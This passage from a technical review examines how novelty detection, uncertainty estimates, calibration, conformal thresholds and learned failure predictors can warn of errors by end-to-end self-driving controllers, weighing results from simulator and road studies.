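Another way to measure novelty is to estimate how common an input is. A density model learns a probability distribution p from the training data, and the novelty score of an input z is −log p(z). Rare inputs have low probability and therefore high scores.

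Density models can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs when they are trained on raw images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than the images they had been trained on. Images that a model rates as more probable take fewer bits to encode. In one model, the house numbers took 2.39 bits per pixel value, while new photographs of animals and vehicles took 3.46.

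*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper, notes that this problem is particularly common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. This is worrying for driving because fog and snow remove detail from a scene. In the DeepGuard tests, however, reconstruction error rose in simulated fog, so not every novelty score has this problem in practice.

One proposed fix uses the difference between probable and typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but typical sequences have about 60 heads, so 100 heads would suggest a different coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether the probabilities a model assigns to inputs are close to the usual values for training data, and treating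 unusually high ones as suspicious too. This method caught the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases.

A density model can also work on a driving network's internal features, the numbers it computes between the image and the output. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried this on recordings from real roads. They reduced the features to 128 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training data as a few dozen overlapping clouds of points. An input far from every cloud gets a high score.

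One test of this novelty score used VAD, an end-to-end planner. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. About 31% of the 5,119 test frames were failures. The score had an AUROC of 0.500 with features from the front camera and 0.526 with features from the planner's overhead view of the scene, so it was little or no better than guessing.

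Results were better for LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. A failure was defined as an average error of more than half a metre in the lanes it had matched to real ones, and AUROC ranged from 0.636 to 0.729 depending on the features. At its chosen threshold, the best version flagged 16% of frames. Flagged frames had an average error of 0.66 metres, against 0.47 metres for the rest, so the score was only somewhat informative about errors.

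There are a few possible reasons for the planner's poor result. The training and test frames come from the same dataset, so probably few of the test scenes were novel. The definition of failure may also have counted many plans that only differed from the human's in speed, which an unusual-looking scene wouldn't predict. After three seconds, the planned position was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's in 79% of the frames that could be scored, but more than a metre to the side in only about 32%. And because these were open-loop tests, nobody knows how many of the plans would have led to misbehaviour. The failures were at least partly predictable, though, since monitors trained on recorded errors did far better on the same frames.

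Other recent work checks for unfamiliar conditions by monitoring prediction errors instead of the scene. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) concerns software that predicts where nearby road users will go. The software's errors tend to switch between a low level in orderly traffic and a high level in complicated interactions, so a monitor designed for one steady level can flag an ordinary switch as a change in conditions. The paper's method models the switching, and it detected changes in conditions better than earlier monitors on three sets of real driving recordings. Because the task was predicting other road users' movements, the results do not show how well the method would warn of a car leaving its lane.

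### Four cases

The simulator and road results are easier to understand if we separate whether the scene resembles the training data from whether the controller's output is correct.

| | Controller is right | Controller is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | No alarm, correctly. The car follows intact lane lines on a sunny motorway. | No alarm, and a missed failure. The car follows clear lines that lead out of its lane. |
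| **Novel scene** | False alarm. The car passes a burnt hillside, and the lane lines are as clear as ever. | Correct alarm. Heavy rain at night hides the road's edge, and the car heads off it. |

Novelty detection works when the system's outputs are right in familiar scenes and wrong in novel ones. It misses wrong outputs in familiar scenes and raises false alarms in novel scenes where the output is right. A better novelty detector wouldn't help in either case. If a burnt hillside is unlike anything in the training data, a perfect detector has to raise an alarm even if the system's output is right.

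In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers by using the labels that recorded which images were unfamiliar. Even when the unfamiliar images showed types of object that the classifier had never been trained to name, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The percentages are specific to these classifiers, but a steering model can also make errors in familiar conditions and steer correctly in unfamiliar ones.

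When a scene is unfamiliar but the controller can handle it, a warning is a false alarm that annoys the driver. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate rose from 4.6% in normal conditions to 11.9% in altered ones, largely because the weather was often unusual without being bad enough to make the car fail. One remedy is to ignore the parts of the image that don't affect steering. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, a 2019 paper, first identifies the areas of the image the steering network relies on, such as the road's edges, and gives only those to the autoencoder. In principle, this would remove the burnt hillside from the autoencoder's input.

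A wrong output in a familiar scene is the more dangerous case, because the driver gets no warning. The faulty networks on sunny roads are one example. The Mountain View crash may be another, since a sunny motorway with a clear line to follow is an ordinary scene for a car sold in California. Restricting the autoencoder to the important parts of the image doesn't help here, because the misleading line is one of those parts.

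The boundary between familiar and novel images is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no step was clearly the point where the images became novel. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, takes the same approach.

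Many tests of novelty detectors for driving don't measure whether rejecting unfamiliar images would prevent errors. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes earlier work by Amini and colleagues, whose autoencoder could tell night driving from the daytime driving it was trained on. That is useful, but a camera's exposure setting could probably do the same. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), researchers trained an autoencoder on 8,413 images of sunny motorways and tested it on fog and city streets. They had no driving network's output to compare it with, so they couldn't measure whether its rejections would have prevented any errors.

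Guérin and colleagues found a way to catch slightly more familiar errors. One of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and a monitor built from all 50,000 treats those images as examples of safe input. Leaving out such mistakes raised the average share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%. This would be harder to do for steering, because engineers would have to decide how far the network's angle can differ from the recorded driver's before it counts as wrong.

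## Measuring the controller's uncertainty about its own output

Unlike SelfOracle's novelty score, an uncertainty estimate comes from the steering network itself. In principle this avoids false alarms at unfamiliar scenes such as burnt hillsides, because a network that can steer correctly there should have low uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the scene, such as when spray blurs a lane line or sensible drivers take different paths around a parked van. More training data won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can help. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on motorways that meets a dirt track. The network still outputs a steering angle, and the angle doesn't show that the training data contained no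 dirt tracks.

### From one steering angle to an uncertainty estimate

Steering networks typically output a single angle with no uncertainty attached, as *Marginally calibrated response distributions for end-to-end learning in autonomous driving* (2021) points out. The simplest change is to add a second output. The network then produces an angle μ and a variance σ², and engineers train both on each recorded angle a by minimising the average of

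(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term penalizes a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalizes a large variance when the error is small. For a given kind of scene, their sum is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. If half of the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left around the obstacle and half steered 10 degrees right, the network still steers straight ahead, but it now also outputs a standard deviation of 10 degrees, which a monitor can detect.

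*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several ways for driving networks to represent uncertainty about their output. Some networks predict a variance for speed and heading, or for every point on a planned path. VADv2 assigns a probability to each of 4,096 candidate paths, so it can represent both ways around an obstacle.

Predicted variance captures how much human drivers differed in scenes like those in the recordings. In a scene unlike them, such as a dirt track, the predicted variance is as unreliable as the predicted steering angle, and it may well be small.

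Ensembles are meant to deal with this. Engineers train several copies of a network on the same recordings, giving each copy different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Where the data settle the answer, the copies end up with similar angles. Elsewhere they are free to differ. For N networks with angles a₁ to a_N and mean ā, the ensemble variance is

s² = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

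Here are invented angles, in degrees, for an ensemble of five.

| Scene | Angles | Mean | s² | Right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bend | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar fork | −4, −3, 2, 3, 2 | 0 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Bend with old lane lines | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.004 | 2.0 |

The variance at the fork is about 2,000 times as large as on the ordinary bend, so a monitor can easily detect the difference. It needs to, because a car that steers by the mean would head between the two branches.

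Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. If they leave it on and pass the same image through the network many times, each pass gives a slightly different angle, and the variance of those angles serves as the uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks but takes many passes per image. When Grewal and colleagues timed both methods, 32 dropout passes took 13.6 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of five networks took 2.5.

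If the network outputs probabilities for a set of actions instead of one angle, software can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let H be the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two actions and 0 for a certain one. The mutual information is

I = H(average probabilities) − average of H over the passes

Suppose two passes each give left and right a probability of 50%. The average is also 50/50, so I = 1 − 1 = 0. The passes agree, and the uncertainty lies in the scene. If one pass gives left 100% and the other gives right 100%, the average is still 50/50, but I = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This disagreement suggests a lack of knowledge.

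### When every network makes the same mistake

The last row of the table is the dangerous one. All five networks follow the old lane lines, and their variance is exactly what it was on the ordinary bend. If a* is the right angle, the networks' average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − a*)² = (ā − a*)² + s²

On the bend with old lines, this is 4.004 = 4 + 0.004. The ensemble variance measures only the 0.004. The 4 comes from an error that all the networks share. Training another fifty copies wouldn't expose it, because they would all learn from recordings in which the clearest line is nearly always the right one. Dropout has the same weakness, since its passes share almost all their weights.

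Something similar can happen with hidden road users. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict what a car will observe next. It warns that the members' predictions may agree even when a vehicle is hidden, if the visible traffic is easy to predict.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that large image classifiers in an ensemble do not reliably disagree more about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks did, which the paper attributes to members making different detection mistakes that partly cancel out when combined.

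### Tests on steering networks

*Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End-to-End Control* (2018) applied dropout to an end-to-end steering network to decide how to combine the network's steering with a person's. Michelmore and colleagues asked whether dropout could predict crashes in a simulator at about 15 mph. They ran 128 dropout passes per image on two networks, one that output a steering angle and one that chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals.

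The first test used 200 hand-labelled images. An image counted as unsafe if about three seconds of travel in the chosen direction would take the car off the road. The variance of the angle identified unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for mutual information. In the crash test, mutual information predicted 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

The paper also reports that in the first five crashes, mutual information first crossed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. At that false-alarm rate, these lead times are weak evidence of advance warning. If each second independently had a 28% chance of a false alarm, a seven-second window with no crash coming would contain at least one alarm about 90% of the time.

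In the steering test in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019), a rival method that averaged several predictions steered more precisely than the paper's own method but gave poorer uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) estimated the probability that a controller would keep a simulated car safe for a limited time in a given scenario, not only the uncertainty of single outputs.

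Grewal and colleagues report the best results for ensembles, which they tested on the same 265 simulated failures they used to re-test SelfOracle. The table compares an ensemble of ten, dropout with 32 passes, and SelfOracle, each at three seconds before the car left the road.

| Cause of failure | Measure | Ensemble | Dropout | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | Failures predicted | 100% | 96% | 89% |
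| | Alarms correct | 43% | 23% | 70% |
| Milder weather | Failures predicted | 79% | 63% | 62% |
| | Alarms correct | 89% | 21% | 33% |
| Faulty network, sunny road | Failures predicted | 87% | 88% | 41% |
| | Alarms correct | 100% | 60% | 56% |

The ensemble's advantage is largest on sunny roads, where novelty detection was weakest. However, the failures came from existing recordings, and the researchers had to train new networks to measure uncertainty, keeping only those that drove several laps without a mistake. The uncertainty in the last two rows therefore apparently came from sound networks shown the view from a car that a faulty network had steered. Those networks are useful as a monitor, but the faulty network's own uncertainty could be a much worse guide to its failures.

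The researchers also chose each method's alarm threshold by its results on these same failures, which probably makes all three methods look better than they are. The paper gives two accounts of where the researchers counted false alarms, one of which includes only sunny laps. If that account is right, the percentages of correct alarms leave out false alarms in bad weather that the car could handle.

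### What a confidence figure means

Some systems report confidence as a percentage. In an example from *CARIL* (2025), a steering system has 95% confidence while the car is steady in its lane and 47% as it drifts out, and the lower figure triggers a correction. The reliability of such figures depends on the model's calibration. A model is calibrated if outputs with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

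The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the outputs into bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every band. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs calibration error with the Brier score. That score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a confident mistake adds a lot to it.

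A controller can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it reports 99% confidence at 1,000 moments and is right at 990 of them, so its calibration error is zero. Suppose also that 980 of those moments were on ordinary roads, where it was always right, and 20 were at roadworks, where it was right only half the time. Its confidence at the roadworks should have been 50%, but the error doesn't show up in the average because roadworks made up only 2% of the moments.

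This matters for interpreting an otherwise encouraging result from Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), they ranked about 113,000 simulated drives by dropout uncertainty. In the least uncertain tenth, 1.01% of drives ended in a collision, a road departure or a failure to finish, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. After they converted uncertainty into a probability of failure, the expected calibration error was just 0.014.

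The ranking is more impressive than the calibration. About 3.6% of drives failed, so a monitor that gave every drive a 3.6% chance of failure would be useless despite having almost no calibration error. An error of 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, is sizeable next to 3.6%. Flagging the most uncertain tenth of drives would catch roughly two-fifths of the failures, and about one in seven flagged drives would be a failure. The ranking also covers whole drives, so it doesn't show how early the uncertainty rose. The controller received the positions of vehicles and road edges directly, so it couldn't misread a camera image.

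With a real camera, confidence can become badly wrong when conditions change. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small robot car on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A separate network used each camera image to estimate the probability that the car would still be safely on course a set number of frames later. The tests included darkness, a blurred camera, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. The average calibration error was 0.274, mostly from overconfidence, and the error in darkness was 0.365.

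The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every confidence by a constant T. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. A value of T fitted to normal driving reduced the error only to 0.218, because the right correction is larger in the dark than in good light. Mao and colleagues therefore made T increase with an anomaly score based mainly on reconstruction error. They also averaged the network's output over slightly altered copies of each image. Together, these changes reduced the error to 0.116.

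Dropout uncertainty would not have worked as the anomaly score. Its AUROC for telling the altered conditions from normal driving was 0.485, no better than guessing, compared with 0.830 for reconstruction error. The correction therefore had to come from a novelty score rather than the network's own uncertainty.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee. Unlike the curve that SelfOracle fits to its errors, it assumes nothing about the shape of the scores. To limit false alarms to 1%, engineers would proceed as follows:

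1. Collect n = 999 calibration cases that the model has not trained on, each a moment of failure-free driving from a separate trip.
2. Compute the uncertainty score for each case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. With a target of α = 0.01, calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the 990th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

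A new score can fall below all 999 calibration scores, between two of them, or above them all, which gives 1,000 possible positions. If the new case comes from the same mix of driving as the calibration cases, every position is equally likely. Ten positions lie above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

The false-alarm rate would be 1% even if the monitor's scores were random, but the monitor would then catch only about 1% of failures. To limit missed failures instead, engineers have to calibrate on recorded failures, ranked by the monitor's safety scores. A target miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 recorded failures.

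The guarantee is also an average. For any one set of 999 cases, the true rate is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. More seriously, the guarantee averages over all kinds of scene, so the rate at the roadworks can still be far worse than elsewhere. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that finite data cannot guarantee the rate for each individual scene without further assumptions.

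Their experiment in the CARLA driving simulator shows the guarantee's drawbacks in practice. They gave a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, the camera view with the planned path drawn on it, and had it classify the path as safe or unsafe. A path was unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The experiment measures this second model's uncertainty rather than the controller's, but the threshold works the same way. They aimed to flag 90% of unsafe paths.

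| Method | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| One threshold for safe and unsafe cases | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Separate threshold for unsafe cases | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Separate threshold, adjusted to similar scenes | 89.6% | 51.8% |

These figures are for Qwen, one of the two models tested. The method in the second row adjusts to similar scenes but treats all cases together, so the many safe cases hide the poor results on unsafe ones. The method in the last row comes close to the target, but does so by raising an alarm on half of all safe paths.

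The third row would have reached 90% if the guarantee had held. It probably fell short because the test used scenarios that were absent from the calibration data, and because neighbouring video frames are too alike to count as separate cases. Real driving has the same problem whenever the weather or the road changes. If snow raises every score, the share of safe moments that exceed the threshold might go from 1% in summer to 20% in January. A threshold calibrated on one city's failures may miss another city's. The calculation does not detect these changes. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" in such cases. Their remedy is to generate data for the new conditions and widen the safety margin to allow for differences between generated and real behaviour, which helps as long as the differences stay within the margin.

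A monitor can invalidate its own guarantee. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) explains that when a car acts on its uncertainty, its behavior changes, the drivers around it respond, and the resulting traffic no longer matches the calibration data. The paper proposes recalibrating and redeploying repeatedly until the traffic and the calibration stabilize.

### Warnings that don't last

Uncertainty scores fluctuate between updates, so engineers often add a persistence rule that lets the car act only if the score stays above the threshold for several updates in a row. At 20 updates a second, if each update had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, about 3,600 updates an hour would exceed it, but there would be only about nine runs of three or more. Real scores are not independent from one update to the next, so the reduction is smaller.

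Requiring three crossings in a row can also filter out real warnings. Suppose a dangerous encounter gives the monitor ten updates, and each has a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. At least one crossing is almost certain, but about 30% of the time no three will be in a row. Requiring crossings in any three of the last five updates would tolerate short gaps but cause more false alarms.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), an October study of ways to supervise a learned controller, includes a simulated collision of this kind. The controller scores many candidate paths and follows the best. The study's monitor computed an uncertainty score from the top 32 paths, which rose when they were evenly matched or when the best was barely ahead of the second. The monitor updated 20 times a second and would request braking after three consecutive scores above about 0.923, a threshold calibrated on 40 routes. When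 a pedestrian appeared in the lane, the uncertainty score crossed the threshold but dropped back before the third update. The monitor didn't request braking, and the car hit the pedestrian. In another scene, with animals crossing the road, the monitor never triggered during the encounter.

On 160 other routes, adding the monitor reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%. The average driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations, barely changed, from 66.7 to 67.6. Most likely, the monitor prevented some collisions but left the car stopped or crawling on other routes until time ran out, which counts as a failure. *AutoAgent0*'s own system, which checks each planned path against separately detected obstacles, succeeded on 83.8%.

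The comparison is somewhat unfair to uncertainty monitoring. It tested one simple score, with one run per route, and the car followed a braking request only if separate rules rated braking above the original path, so some alarms may have had no effect. But the score also has a basic flaw. It is high on an empty road, because the controller rates thirty-two nearly identical safe paths about equally. If the controller overlooks a pedestrian, it can rate one path straight through the pedestrian well above the rest, which makes the score low.

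## Predicting failures from past failures

Failure prediction starts from a record of the controller's errors. Engineers label the moments before each error and train a second model to tell them apart from ordinary driving. The second model's score estimates how likely an error is, even if the scene looks familiar and the controller is confident.

Training a monitor on past failures covers, in principle, the case that novelty detection and ensembles both miss. If a controller has followed old lane lines many times, a monitor trained on recordings of those failures might learn to recognize the situation. But engineers need to record failures before they can train the monitor, and it learns only about the kinds of failure they recorded.

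### Where the labels come from

One source of labels is disagreement with human drivers. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera-based driving model's outputs with what human drivers had done and trained a predictor on the size of the difference. This method labels every frame, but it also counts a safe path as an error if it differs from the driver's.

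Failure predictors can also learn from disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) trained a predictor on sensor recordings of up to ten seconds, without looking inside the driving software. The same group's *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used only sequences of planned paths as input, taken from data with more than 2,600 disengagements over six months of BMW test drives.

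*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) averages the outputs of two models to predict failures. One uses camera images to recognise difficult situations, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead. The other uses vehicle data to detect sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. Together they predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

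Seven seconds would be enough for most drivers to respond, but if the monitor judged one seven-second stretch after another, it would raise about 100 false alarms an hour. The test data also seem to have contained far more failures than normal driving does. The paper gives 14 hours of driving, and a 2021 press release from the Technical University of Munich, *New early warning system for self-driving cars*, gives about 2,500 interventions. If both figures describe the same data, there was about one intervention every 20 seconds, which suggests that the data consisted of short clips cut from around the interventions.

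Disengagement labels are also noisy because drivers take over for many reasons. *DRARL* (2025) tries to separate takeovers caused by a failure of the driving software from casual ones, which have nothing to do with such a failure. It predicts how nearby road users are likely to move and looks for one that did something unexpected, such as a pedestrian who sped up instead of yielding. In tests, it correctly identified 568 of 600 frames from casual takeovers.

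The noise is probably worse in customers' cars. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 162 hours of everyday driving with Level 2 systems, including 1,793 takeovers. At about 11 an hour, most were probably ordinary choices, such as turning off the main road. When the researchers hid the driver's pedal and steering inputs and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, no model predicted takeovers much better than guessing. This is weak evidence about whether controller errors are predictable, but it suggests that raw takeovers are a poor substitute for them.

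A simulator avoids this problem because it records exactly when the car crashed. Engineers then mark every frame within a window of length W before the crash. For a failure at time t*, the label at time t is

y(t) = 1 if 0 ≤ t* − t ≤ W, and 0 otherwise

With 20 frames a second and a two-second window, a crash at frame 1,000 makes frames 960 to 1,000 positive. Frame 959 is negative, though it looks almost the same as frame 960. If another car cuts in at frame 985, the first 25 positive frames show nothing wrong, but training pushes the monitor to score them highly. A longer window adds more such frames, while a shorter one trains the monitor to warn later.

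Engineers can also label plans without waiting for a crash. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used real recordings to compare each planned path with where the other road users went. A plan counted as a collision if it came within a metre of one of them, which happened in 7% to 8% of frames. Their system, RiskMonitor, learns to predict these collisions from what the controller has computed at the time.

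### A probe inside the controller

The Structured Representation Probe, which Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, published in October, uses crash labels from a simulator and a controller's internal features. These features come as tokens, each a list of numbers that represents one road user, one piece of road or the car's own intended movement. The method works as follows:

1. Let the controller drive simulated routes, and save its tokens at every step.
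2. Record each collision, red-light or stop-sign violation, and departure from the route. Mark the two seconds before each one as positive.
3. For each of the three kinds of token, learn a list of weights w and a constant b. A token x then gets the risk score ℓ = w·x + b.
4. Combine the scores of all N tokens into g = log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ)], and convert g into a number between 0 and 1 with r = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).
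5. During training only, add three outputs that predict the type of failure: a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian, a collision with a fixed object, or a rule violation.
6. Choose an alarm threshold on separate routes, and raise an alarm whenever r reaches it.

The controller never changes. The probe has only about 800 to 2,300 adjustable parameters and adds at most 2.7% to the controller's running time.

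The formula in step 4 lets a single dangerous token raise the risk for the whole scene. Suppose a scene has 100 tokens, of which 99 score −4 and one, a car about to cut in, scores 6. Averaging the scores gives −3.9, a risk of 2%, whereas the formula gives g ≈ 1.4, a risk of 80%. Dividing by N keeps a busy scene from looking dangerous merely because it has more tokens. Without that division, 200 harmless tokens at −4 would give a risk of 79% instead of 2%.

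### How many failures it catches, and how early

Liang and colleagues tested the probe on three end-to-end controllers, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, in the CARLA simulator. They trained it on 132 routes, chose thresholds on 44 and tested on another 44. They mainly compared the probe with a temporal-consistency monitor, which raises an alarm when the controller's plans and commands change erratically from one moment to the next.

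The table shows results with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm in the preceding two seconds. The mean lead time counts a missed failure as zero.

| Controller | Monitor | AUROC | Event recall | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| | SRP | 0.833 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57% | 0.77 s |
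| | SRP | 0.868 | 73% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72% | 1.16 s |
| | SRP | 0.853 | 71% | 1.23 s |

SRP ranks moments better on all three controllers, but on DriveTransformer and VAD it catches no more failures. For the failures it did catch, the average warning was about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds (mean lead time divided by recall). Alarms more than two seconds before a failure didn't count, so no warning could be longer than that. When the researchers counted alarms up to three seconds ahead, the mean lead times rose to between 0.98 and 1.71 seconds.

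These results use thresholds chosen on the test routes, which engineers couldn't do for a real car. With thresholds fixed in advance on the separate routes, SRP still did best on UniAD and VAD. On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency caught 60% of failures and SRP caught 44%, even though SRP raised slightly more false alarms. Their mean lead times were 0.71 and 0.62 seconds, respectively.

Part of the explanation may be that the test counts a single alarmed frame in the two-second window as a success. Scattered alarms can therefore catch a failure by chance, as in Michelmore and colleagues' crash test. Another monitor in the comparison had an AUROC of 0.496 on DriveTransformer, no better than guessing, and still caught 32% of failures.

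The frame-by-frame figures support this explanation. With the fixed thresholds on DriveTransformer, temporal consistency flagged 13% of the frames before failures and 4% of the rest. SRP flagged 26% and 5%, so its alarms were more closely tied to failures, but it caught fewer of them. Only the first failure on each route counted, so there were at most 44 failures to catch, too few for small differences in recall to mean much.

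Learning from failures explains some of SRP's advantage, regardless of where the features come from. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the temporal-consistency measurements, AUROC on DriveTransformer rose from 0.715 to 0.791, and the classifier caught 53% of failures. Training did not raise AUROC on UniAD or VAD, so the internal features may matter more for those models.

Simple physics calculations can give a similar amount of warning before collisions. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recorded how long before simulated collisions two standard safety measures crossed their limits. Time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, crossed its limit 2.24 seconds before the collision on average. The braking needed to avoid the collision crossed its limit only 0.23 seconds before. Neither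 measure would warn of a drift towards an empty verge, and these lead times don't show how often time to collision would raise false alarms in dense traffic.

### Does the network know it is failing?

SRP's results could suggest that a controller has some internal sign that it is about to fail, even when its steering doesn't show it. A September audit by Advani and colleagues tested that idea by comparing monitors that use internal features with monitors that use only the controller's inputs and outputs. For VAD, the input-output monitor used the car's motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. For LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network, it used the predicted lanes.

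| Failure to predict | Internal features | Without internal features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: path averages over 2 m from the human's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path is over 1 m to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary and the human's doesn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: average lane error over 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

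By AUROC, internal features predict failure well on their own, but the monitors without them do better. Adding internal features to those monitors does not detectably improve them.

The comparison in the first two rows is somewhat circular, because the label depends on the planned path and one monitor is given that path. The researchers therefore added failures that depend on information that monitor isn't given, such as the road boundary in the third row. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, the two kinds of monitor performed about equally (0.705 and 0.703), and neither was very good.

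The audit also shows how easily a weak comparison could mislead. For a combined measure of path error and collision, internal features scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's motion and command alone and 0.815 for the path and command. The internal features seem to add useful information when compared with either of these, but motion, command and path together scored 0.900.

VAD's internal features contain at least as much information as its path, since VAD computes the path from them. But a small monitor probably learns more easily from 24 relevant numbers than from 512 that also encode many other things.

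A monitor can predict failures without detecting any error. Advani and colleagues defined failure as a heading more than 10 degrees from the human driver's, and a monitor given only the route command scored 0.795 because such failures are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors had learned that turns are difficult, which is useful but doesn't help a driver identify which turn is going wrong.

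Evidence from inside other controllers suggests that they often represent a coming crash only late. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict where nearby vehicles would be a few seconds later from a controller's features. In a controller trained by behavioural cloning, the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit became clear only in the last second or so before the collision. A controller trained by trial and error in simulation showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a firm conclusion.

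Jeon and colleagues then altered the features that represented another vehicle's future position. The controllers' plans changed in 113 of 181 cases across three models, often towards a safer path. So these controllers can often use a correct prediction. A monitor triggered by the same signal would give about a second's warning.

A monitor may have even less to detect when the controller misses an object entirely. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, 11% to 21% of colliding plans involved an object that the controller had missed. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better version of RiskMonitor caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects and 18% of its collisions with missed ones. The gap was smaller for the other controllers and disappeared for two of them, so their features must contain some information about objects they failed to report.

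A network's features can show that its situation is risky, but this is weaker than a sign that its output is wrong. In the audit, an outside observer with the car's motion and planned path could predict failures at least as well as one using the network's features.

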